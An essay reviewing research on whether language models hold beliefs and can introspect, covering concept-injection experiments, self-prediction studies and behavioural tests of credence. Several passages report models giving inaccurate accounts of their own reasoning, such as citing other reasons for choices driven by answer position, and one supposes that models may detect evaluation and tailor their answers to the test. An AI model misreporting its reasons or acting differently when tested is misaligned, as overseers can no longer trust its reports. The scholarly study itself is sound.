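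Someone who questions a language model is in much the same position as the teacher. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". She then asks whether it believes this, and it answers yes. To give the second answer, the model needs only whatever led it to write "Canberra" and a habit of writing "I believe it" about anything it would assert. It could easily pick up this habit from human writing, since people who call Canberra the capital hardly ever deny believing it. In effect, the model follows the transparency method, and Byrne's rule would let it do so without looking inward.

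The two answers agree, but the second gives the user no new evidence that the model has beliefs. The effect of the report on her opinion depends on a ratio:

odds after the report = odds before × Pr(report, if it has the belief) ÷ Pr(report, if it doesn't)

Both probabilities assume that the model has already called Canberra the capital. Suppose she starts out 50 per cent confident that the model has the belief. If it would add "I believe it" 99 times in 100 whether or not it has the belief, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50 per cent. If a system without the belief would add those words only 33 times in 100, the ratio is 3 and she should move to 75 per cent. Block's machine would print "I believe it" as often as a system with the belief, because its replies are the ones his aunt would have given.

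A user who already has good reason to think that the model has beliefs can still learn from the report which beliefs it has, just as she could from the word "Canberra". The same is true of people. A woman's "I believe it's raining" adds little to "It's raining", but we don't need such statements to find out that people have beliefs, because we know how much they resemble us in other ways.

If the user then asks whether the model really has beliefs or only produces words, thinking about Australia won't help answer the question. A model that answers "Canberra is the capital, but as an AI I don't have beliefs" resembles Turri's Ellie, who denied having beliefs because of a theory. The model's denial probably depends on what it learned about machines in training, and different training might have led it to write that it does have beliefs. For better evidence, the user would need a report that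 a system without the belief would be much less likely to produce than a system with it.

### Competing definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model's statement about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the statement. They asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. They concluded that the model was imitating what human writers say about their work.

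Comșa and Shanahan reached a different verdict about a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model has no direct access to this setting. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", noted how plain the sentence was, and concluded that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the conclusion through the sentence. This is also very close to Ryle's account of self-knowledge, since the model judged itself by its own words, as an observer would.

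Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can now say correctly that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading he relied on, but he hasn't introspected. They therefore say that a model introspects only if it has privileged access, meaning that it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power could work out a great deal from the model's activations.

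The temperature reports failed this standard. Song and colleagues asked four models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at many different temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature was. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of another model whose sentence they had read.

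In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its own state as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The state must affect the report without passing through text that the model has already written. The model must also represent the state *as* its own, not merely put it into words. For example, if researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to write "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

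The Canberra report fares differently under each definition.

| Statement | Causal link | Better access than an outsider's | All four of Lindsey's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read the poem aloud" | No | No | No |
| "My temperature is high", judged from a sentence it wrote | Yes, when accurate | No | No, it relies on text already written |
| "I believe that Canberra is the capital" | Yes, if it has the belief | No, anyone can ask it for the capital | Probably not, it may only be putting the belief into words |

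Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise separate Byrne's method from the ability to inspect one's own hidden states. They think privileged access isn't enough for that ability either, because everything a model does depends on its activations, even tasks nobody calls introspection, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. To inspect its hidden states, the model would also need states that are *about* its other states.

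### Predicting one's own answers

One way to test for privileged access is to use another model as the outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did this with models that are now old:

1. They trained a model on 30,000 examples of questions about its own answers, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if someone asked it to complete a certain sentence.
2. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's answers.
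3. They asked both to predict the first model's answers on new sets of tasks.

Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent when predicting its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent when predicting GPT-4o's. After the first 10,000 examples of Llama's answers, further examples hardly improved GPT-4o's predictions. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without telling it how its answers would change elsewhere. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

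This is good evidence of privileged access, though only after special training and for very simple facts. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second letter. If so, it learns what it would say by dealing with the original question, which is something like what Evans did when he considered armies and alliances. That would also explain why the models failed to predict features of longer pieces, such as the name of a story's main character, since they couldn't compose a whole piece internally in one go.

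The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer under pressure, such as when the user replied "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. Yet a user who wants to know whether an answer reflects a settled belief would care much more about whether the model will stick to it than about the second letter. The engineer who has just judged a bridge safe is similarly limited in predicting whether she will keep to her judgment.

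Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) also pointed out, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, that a model may predict a very different model badly for reasons that have nothing to do with introspection. They therefore compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. None of the models had special training in predicting itself.

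"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. It measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce, then asked the model questions such as which was better English. The models usually favoured the grammatical sentence on both tests, but the strength of their preferences on one test was only weakly correlated with the strength on the other (at most 0.25). More importantly, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The same was true when the models had to say which of two words would better continue a text, even when the text was a random string of words and there was no right answer.

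So these models gave good answers about English without any sign of using information about their own tendencies. The transparency method would lead us to expect this, since a model asked which sentence is better can answer by assessing the sentences. But this negative result covers only models without special training, so it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues.

### Noticing an inserted thought

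Both of these studies compared models' answers with their behaviour, whereas Lindsey changed a model's internal states directly. To obtain a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations in response to a prompt about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might insert "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it noticed one, and added the bread pattern while it answered. An observer who saw only the prompt could not tell whether he had inserted anything.

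Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models he tested, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when it was inserted at the best strength and layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before writing the word, so that it couldn't be relying on its own text. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the models in ordinary use reported one. Inserting the patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

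Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the Swedish studies of choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's own answer, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier states, a kind of check that many of the Swedish participants seem not to have made. But the experiment also shows that the model can be made wrong about itself, because it claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

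Researchers have since repeated the basic result with open models and investigated what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted 821 concepts into two very large models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen reported an insertion in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If it had detected some of the content, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the right answer, such as "bicycle" for "car".

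Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that *something* is unusual and then make up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people make up their reasons. The models were also rather suggestible. At one setting where Qwen's detection seemed most genuine, the model claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel that it had hands. It reported inserted thoughts more often, so suggestibility doesn't explain the whole effect.

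Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect an *internal* disturbance. They added trials in which they inserted nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed to detect insertions, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, often reported an inserted thought in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, the models still couldn't reliably tell an inserted thought from manipulated text. These results fit a general sensitivity to anything odd. Singh and colleagues accept that they don't show the models can't introspect, since a person might also notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from.

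The newest of these studies suggests that the task is easier than it first appears. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

| Stage of training | Model's own answer | Simple probe |
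|---|---|---|
| Before any training | Not reported | 37.2% |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 11.1% | 98.3% |
| Released base model | 89.6% | 99.1% |

The model scored 89.6 per cent, but a simple probe could find the disturbed sentence almost every time, long before the model could identify it. Even in a network with random weights, a probe could often detect the disturbance. A model may therefore need only to learn to use information that is already easy to find, which doesn't require a general ability to inspect itself. The score also fell to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues made the disturbance a few layers later.

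### Reports about beliefs in particular

Being able to notice a disturbance doesn't mean that one knows what one believes. A person can tell that she is dizzy and still be wrong about whether she believes in an afterlife. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing knowledge of one's own beliefs by asking models about states that the researchers call beliefs.

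Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts such as a claim, attributed to an encyclopaedia, that the capital of France is New York. The model then has two competing candidates, Paris and New York. To measure the strength of each, they copied the model's activations into a separate run of the same model, which put their content into words, and counted how often each city appeared. They labelled the results low, middle or high. They then showed the model 30 prompts with these labels and asked it to predict the labels for other prompts.

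The models did better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that did at least as well using only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later activations.

| Candidate whose strength was predicted | Model's predictions | Classifiers given only two names |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, Llama | 46% | 49–50% |
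| False suggestion, Llama | 54% | 55–57% |
| True answer, Gemma | 48% | 55–57% |
| False suggestion, Gemma | 42% | 48–50% |

The names alone evidently carry enough information for scores like these, even if the classifiers learned from more examples than the models saw. Singh and colleagues suspect that the useful information is how common a name is, since models recall facts about well-known places more easily. If so, a model could predict its own state as an outsider would, from whether the place in the question is famous.

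Two further results from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues are harder to dismiss. On prompts where Llama and Gemma differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. When the researchers strengthened the false suggestion inside Gemma without changing the prompt, Gemma predicted "high" for that suggestion in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17. Singh and colleagues reply that this change may have disturbed a calculation about the names rather than a report on the model's state. Both groups think settling this would require finding the mechanism.

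Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count a representation as a belief if it emerges in response to the prompt and guides the answer, even if the model doesn't hold it to be true. This is weaker than belief in the ordinary sense. A man who hears that the capital of France is New York and thinks "No, it's Paris" has both cities in mind but believes only that the capital is Paris. The models also had to predict a number from 1 to 3 without being told what it measured, so the researchers weren't asking them what they believed.

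A more telling test would ask about something the transparency method can't reach. A model that has only read a false claim in its prompt and one trained on documents that support it might both say that they believe it, though Slocum and colleagues found the second harder to argue out of it. If the models could also say how firmly they would hold to the claim, and do so more accurately than another model that had read the same answers, their reports would tell us something about their beliefs that their assertions didn't. The "Are you sure?" experiment came nearest to this and found no advantage. (A model's stated probabilities may still help to predict its decisions, even if it gets them by thinking about the question and not about itself.)

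### What training teaches a model to write about itself

Models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, and Lindsey warns that this gives them a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents whether or not they are. The elephant poem is a harmless example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that judges the evidence for privileged access to be mixed, describes a more worrying example from 2023. Researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option too, but they generally gave other reasons for their choices, just as the shoppers never mentioned where the clothes were lying.

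Developers also train models to talk about themselves in set ways, and this can hide an ability as well as imitate one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, before it had learned to act as an assistant, claimed to notice inserted thoughts about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there were any. In OLMo, the ability to tell the difference appeared only with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. (OLMo's success at finding the disturbed sentence before such training doesn't contradict this, because a model can choose among nine sentences without deciding whether to say yes.)

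The same training seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate for insertions rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly finds that information about an insertion appears in a model's middle layers and then weakens before it reaches the output. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore poor evidence that no part of it detected the insertion.

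People's denials that they believe something deserve less trust than their statements that they do, partly because they can fail to notice a belief. A model's denial that it has any beliefs may deserve even less trust, because its developers may have rewarded it for saying so and could just as easily have rewarded the opposite. If they trained one copy of a model to write that it has beliefs and another to write that it only predicts text, both copies could still answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, correct users who said "Sydney", and plan trips to the Australian parliament in Canberra.

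## Testing language models for belief by their behaviour

Suppose one copy of a model writes that it has beliefs and another writes that it has none, but both treat Canberra as the capital of Australia in everything else they write. One might ignore what they write about themselves and judge what they believe from the rest. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a theory on which this would be reasonable. According to superficialism, what someone believes depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe, and not on how their brain or program works underneath. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that techniques for looking inside a model, such as probes, are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers ground them in what the model does.

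Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He argues that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude, and that we care about their internal workings only because they support these things.

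He counts conscious experiences, such as the alien's horror, as part of the surface, so a machine without experiences could be at most an in-between case. But he expects people to disagree for a long time about whether machines are conscious. He therefore suggests a second concept, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

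- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so, or something that fits, when the matter is relevant to what it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from it.
- It usually draws conclusions from it, together with its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it is about to write.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence against the claim.

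A model that only ever produced "Paris" in reply to one question would fail, because it wouldn't use the claim to plan a trip or correct a mistake. (Block's lookup table could pass, so anyone who denies that it has beliefs will want to add a condition about how the answers come about.)

Early in 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions because their answers were too inconsistent. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. On 11 March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then worked out that the atomic number must be 27 but again called the element iron, and finally gave the correct answer, cobalt. He made an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, on which models' answers were already very stable.

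Those models are long out of date, and Schwitzgebel wrote that the situation was changing fast, so his verdict can't be applied to the models of late 2026. The waffles were also a poor test, since many people have no settled opinion about breakfast. The manganese question was a better test, because a person who firmly believed that element 27 is cobalt wouldn't call it iron halfway through her answer.

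Schwitzgebel's conditions don't specify how often "often" is. He regards this as an advantage, because how much consistency we should demand depends on why we are asking. If a hospital robot fetches pills from a drawer, a nurse wants to know whether it will go straight there. If somebody has moved the pills, she can explain why the robot still goes to that drawer by saying it thinks the pills are there. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) likewise treats belief as a "shallow" concept that depends fairly little on how a system is built, and suggests ascribing it by degrees. That seems sensible for the robot, but it leaves open how to measure the degree.

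### Rationality and truth

Interpretationists also rely on behaviour, but they ascribe beliefs and desires together. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to language models in 2025. On their account, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Goldstein and Lederman ascribe to each conversation a desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals the prompt specifies. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that under interpretationism a system can have beliefs without being conscious or having any particular inner workings.

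The two approaches can treat the same inconsistency differently. Schwitzgebel takes a model's changing answers about waffles as a sign that it has no belief* about them. An interpretationist would first ask whether some simple combination of beliefs and desires predicts the changes. For instance, the model might have no preference and want to give the user an answer, or it might want to agree with whatever the user seems to think.

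Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give an example in which ascribing a desire helps explain a machine's behaviour. In a simulated town called Smallville, a program stores each resident's observations and plans as sentences, and passes the important ones to a language model that determines what the resident does next. One resident's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in the town and asked them what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these conversations would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. One could object that a sentence in a file explains them just as well, but they would reply that, in such a system, having that sentence in its file is the best candidate for having the desire.

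Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that more is needed, because a belief is defective if it is false. A man can imagine that he is the head chef of a French restaurant without any defect, but if he falsely believes it, his belief is defective even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen. A model trained only to predict text might represent goldfish as forgetful because people often write that they are. This is false, but it helps the model predict what people write, which is all that its training required. The representation therefore isn't defective by the standard that applies to it, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that it isn't a belief.

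They think later training can change this. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model so that it gets higher ratings. If the raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of the standard for the model's internal states, and those states can become beliefs.

Raters can only reward what *seems* true to them, so a critic might say that the model's states track the raters' opinions rather than the truth. But a pupil whose teacher marks her work is in much the same position, and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs about history. Hofweber and colleagues disagree more deeply with Schwitzgebel about whether a model's past matters. They could ascribe beliefs to one model and deny them to another that would behave identically in every situation, because developers had trained the two for different purposes. Schwitzgebel would have to treat the two alike, because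 he ascribes beliefs by a model's surface, which doesn't include its history.

The argument also makes inconsistency harder to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A model that contradicts itself might be irrational like the person or arational like the toaster.

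### One credence behind sixteen answers

The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues in a blog post that any test for beliefs needs some standard of rationality. Without one, we could make sense of any behaviour by ascribing strange enough beliefs and desires. For example, we could say that a man who keeps walking into lamp-posts wants the bruises. But predictable behaviour isn't enough to show belief, since many things behave predictably without believing anything. Wilder therefore looks for behaviour that an observer can predict by ascribing a belief.

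Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, designed a test of this kind for questions with a yes-or-no answer. They took 500 cases from each of three domains:

- In medicine, the model read a profile of a patient, including age, blood pressure problems and salt intake. The question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the party game Werewolf, where villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves, the model read a transcript of a game in progress. The question was whether a particular player was a werewolf.
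- In social science, the model read a description of an experiment that compared two conditions. The question was whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

Nine models each gave 16 separate answers about every case. Three of these were judgements of how likely the answer was to be yes, given as a number, as a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient for the disease. One prompt left the decision entirely to the model, and the other 12 gave it a rule or payoffs. They formed four sets of three, and within each set a rational agent who cared only about the stated payoffs would make the same decision every time. In one set, for example, she should act if her credence is at least one third:

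| Framing | What the prompt specifies |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one |

If her credence is z, her expected gain from the bet is 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1 points, which is positive when z is above one third. The other sets had thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

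Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, the model's credence, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. For decisions, they assumed that

logit Pr(act) = a + b logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). Each decision prompt has its own a and b. The number b, which must be positive, measures how sharply the model's decisions respond to its credence. The model is as likely to act as not when logit(z) = −a/b, so this is its threshold.

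Suppose that a is 2.77 and b is 4. Then −a/b is about −0.69, the logit of one third, so the threshold is a credence of about one third. At a credence of 0.2, logit(z) is −1.39, so logit Pr(act) is 2.77 − 5.55 = −2.78, and the model acts about 6 per cent of the time. At a credence of 0.5, logit(z) is 0, and the model acts about 94 per cent of the time. A model with an a of 0.69 and a b of 1 has the same threshold, but its probability of acting changes much less sharply around it.

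| Credence z | Chance of acting if a = 2.77, b = 4 | Chance of acting if a = 0.69, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 33% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 67% |

The test itself had three steps:

1. Smolin and Wilder used some of the cases to estimate a and b for each prompt, along with the rest of the formula.
2. For a new case, they worked out z from the model's three judgements of likelihood.
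3. They used z to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, working out z from the decisions and predicting the judgements.

For the most capable models, a single hidden number for each case predicted the model's answers to different prompts well, which would not be possible if those answers were unrelated. When a model had answered the same prompt differently in two cases, the predictions ranked the cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference.

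Weaker models did much worse. Their chance of acting still rose with z, but gradually and unevenly, as in the last column of the table. Strong models came closer to following a rule of acting whenever z passed a threshold. The formula's predictions for the strongest models also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder applied it to a framing or domain they hadn't used to fit it.

For the best models, predictions based on the model's stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide. This is good evidence that a strong model's words can reveal its credence, but it isn't evidence of introspection, since the model could answer by considering the patient rather than its own beliefs.

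Framing also affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher credence before they would act if the prompt described the action as a bet, even though the payoffs hadn't changed. Smolin and Wilder note that a dislike of risk might make this reasonable. In the strongest models, framing effects largely disappeared, and the thresholds were close to those in the prompts. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

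A skeptic could reply that a spreadsheet would pass this test perfectly if it calculated each patient's risk and compared it with a threshold. The strong models did more than that, since they derived usable estimates from ordinary prose in three unrelated domains. But every prompt included an instruction to give reasoning before the answer, so the model could have written out an estimate each time and then applied the rule. That would still be acting on a credence, and people do it too, but the model may have formed a new opinion for every prompt, like the woman who looks out of the window only because someone asks her whether she believes it's raining. The test therefore provides evidence about the second and fourth of Schwitzgebel's conditions only within a narrow range of decisions, and very little evidence about whether a model keeps a belief when a user challenges it.

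### Betting against one's own forecast

Other researchers have found that models often act against their stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast future events. Separately, they gave each model a prediction market's probability and asked it to bet, stressing that it should bet according to its beliefs. No model placed more than 79 per cent of its bets on the side its own forecast favoured, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not.

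Choosing the right side of a bet takes some thought. If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the market gives it 90 per cent, the model should bet against the event because the price is too high, even though the event is likely to happen by the model's own forecast. A model that bets on the event may have misunderstood betting rather than failed to use its forecast. But misunderstanding can't easily explain all such mistakes, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on the toss of a fair coin.

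Another explanation is that the models treated the market's price as evidence. A sensible forecaster who learned that others thought an event 90 per cent likely might raise her estimate from 70 to 80 per cent. Because 80 is still below 90, she should still bet against the event, but less heavily. Learning from the market can therefore explain why models' bets were smaller than their forecasts justified, but not why they bet on the opposite side from the one their forecasts favoured.

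Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool that always found the right answer, to use only if they were unsure. The models tended to search more when their confidence was low, but for most of them the connection was only moderate, and for some it was close to zero. When a user said an answer was wrong, models were somewhat more willing to give it up if they were unsure of it, but they sometimes abandoned confident answers and defended doubtful ones. How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy only weakly predicted how consistently it acted on that confidence (the average correlation was 0.17).

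These findings conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem to. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when its credence is above 0.6, although the payoffs justify accepting at one third. Pal and colleagues would find that it often fails to act on its beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder could predict its decisions almost perfectly because its threshold, though too high, stays the same. The newest models in Smolin and Wilder's study are also much more capable than GPT-4o.

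Newer work doesn't fully solve the problem. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) compares what a model says it believes with the move it makes at the same moment in Regent Chess, a game with hidden information, and finds that the two can differ. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2026 paper by Chacha Chen and colleagues as evidence that models' stated probabilities break the laws of probability. They reply that people's stated probabilities do too, and that we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

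*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a 2026 paper by Wilder's student Khurram Yamin and colleagues, uses a subtler test. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30 per cent chance of disease but decides to screen only one of them. If the patients it screens in such cases are ill more often than those it does not, the model must be using information that its stated probability leaves out. According to Wilder, strong models come close to passing this test but do not fully pass it.

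*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This is a drawback for users who want correct answers. But Ramsey held that the strength of a belief is how far someone is prepared to act on it, and by that standard stated confidence is a suitable measure of how strongly a model believes its answer.

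### The same choices from different credences

Even perfectly consistent choices don't settle what an agent believes. Suppose a woman doesn't care whether she wins a picnic hamper if it rains tomorrow or the same hamper if it stays dry. It seems to follow that her credence in rain is ½. But a picnic hamper may be worth less to her in the rain. Let p be her credence in rain, and let the hamper be worth 1 to her on a dry day and v on a wet one. If she is indifferent, then

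p × v = (1 − p) × 1.

If v is 1, then p is ½. If the hamper is worth only half as much in the rain, v is ½ and p is ⅔. More bets won't help an observer tell these two cases apart, so long as rain halves the value of every prize. Here p and v measure the same two unknowns, belief and desire, that the neighbour couldn't separate by watching the man leave without his umbrella. Wilder mentions the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that someone with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if she had definite credences and were maximising her expected utility. But the theorem picks out a single set of credences only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her whatever the weather.

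Smolin and Wilder's hidden number has the same weakness. If we double the odds that the model with a = 2.77 and b = 4 gives to each patient's being ill, a credence of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) becomes one third (1 to 2). If we also change a to 0, the model's threshold for screening rises from one third to one half, and its chance of screening each patient stays the same. So we can't tell from its decisions whether it thinks the disease unlikely and screens at a low threshold, or thinks it more likely and screens at a higher one. Smolin and Wilder choose between these by assuming that the probability the model *states* is, on average, its credence. Their test of behaviour therefore relies on the model's own statements to fix where its credences lie on the scale, although it can check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

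Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018 about agents that may be irrational. Even an observer who sees everything an agent would do can't work out what it wants, because she would also need to know how well it pursues what it wants. A chess player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win or a superb player who wants to lose. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd explanations are about as simple as the best one. One is that the player is perfectly rational and wants only to make exactly the moves he makes. To exclude such explanations, the observer has to assume something about what agents like him want or how they reason. The theorem concerns desires, but an observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs either is in a worse position.

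We make such assumptions about people without noticing, because we know roughly what other people want. With a language model, researchers can try to supply the desires by stating the payoffs in the prompt, which helps to some extent. When Smolin and Wilder's strongest model read four different thresholds for acting, it began to act when its stated probability was close to each one. If the odds it really assigned were twice those it stated, it would have had to misapply every threshold in the same proportion to produce this result. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

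Instructions help only if the model adopts them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models that could either answer a question, with a penalty for being wrong, or abstain. They kept answering when they should have abstained, even after the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide. The paper concludes that the models' confidence and actions are deeply disconnected. But a model that acted on its confidence and didn't mind the penalty would also keep answering. Penalties, like the money that economists pay people for honest forecasts, work only if the subject cares about them, and we can't assume that a model does.

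Models may also suspect that they are being tested. A prompt that offers 19 points if a patient has kidney disease doesn't read like a message from a clinic. If a model concludes that there is no patient, its decision to recommend screening may show how it thinks a careful model should answer, rather than what it would do for someone who might be ill. It could also tailor its stated probability to the test, so agreement between the probability and the decision wouldn't rule this out. Researchers can make their prompts more realistic, but to know whether this worked, they would need to know what the model believed about its situation.

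### Who the believer is

A model can take part in many conversations at once, and it may give different answers in them. Before we ask whether its answers fit together, we have to decide which answers belong to the same believer. Beckmann and Butlin discuss these candidates:

| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The program with everything it learned in training | It behaves too differently in different conversations |
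| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation may move between machines, and one machine may handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model in a single conversation | Its character can change partway through |
| Thread | A whole conversation, even if another model takes over | The new model has to form its own internal states |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which the model has one character | It begins with access to another character's past |
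| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character wherever it appears | Its conversations don't share a memory |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that we talk to threads. He thinks these are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each tied to the memory of a conversation. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein similarly says that each conversation is roughly its own agent. Goldstein worries that people talk about role play because they have looked for one set of beliefs for the whole model and failed to find it.

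Others think there is no lasting believer. According to Keeling and Street (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the characters in conversations with language models exist only in the user's mind, since several models on different machines may contribute to a single character. Birch holds that hardly anything except the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries internal states forward from earlier words, and that some of these resemble plans. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and guided the words that led up to "rabbit". If another model had taken over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". They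 think a conversation that switched models in this way would contain two minds, one after the other, which counts against Chalmers's account of threads.

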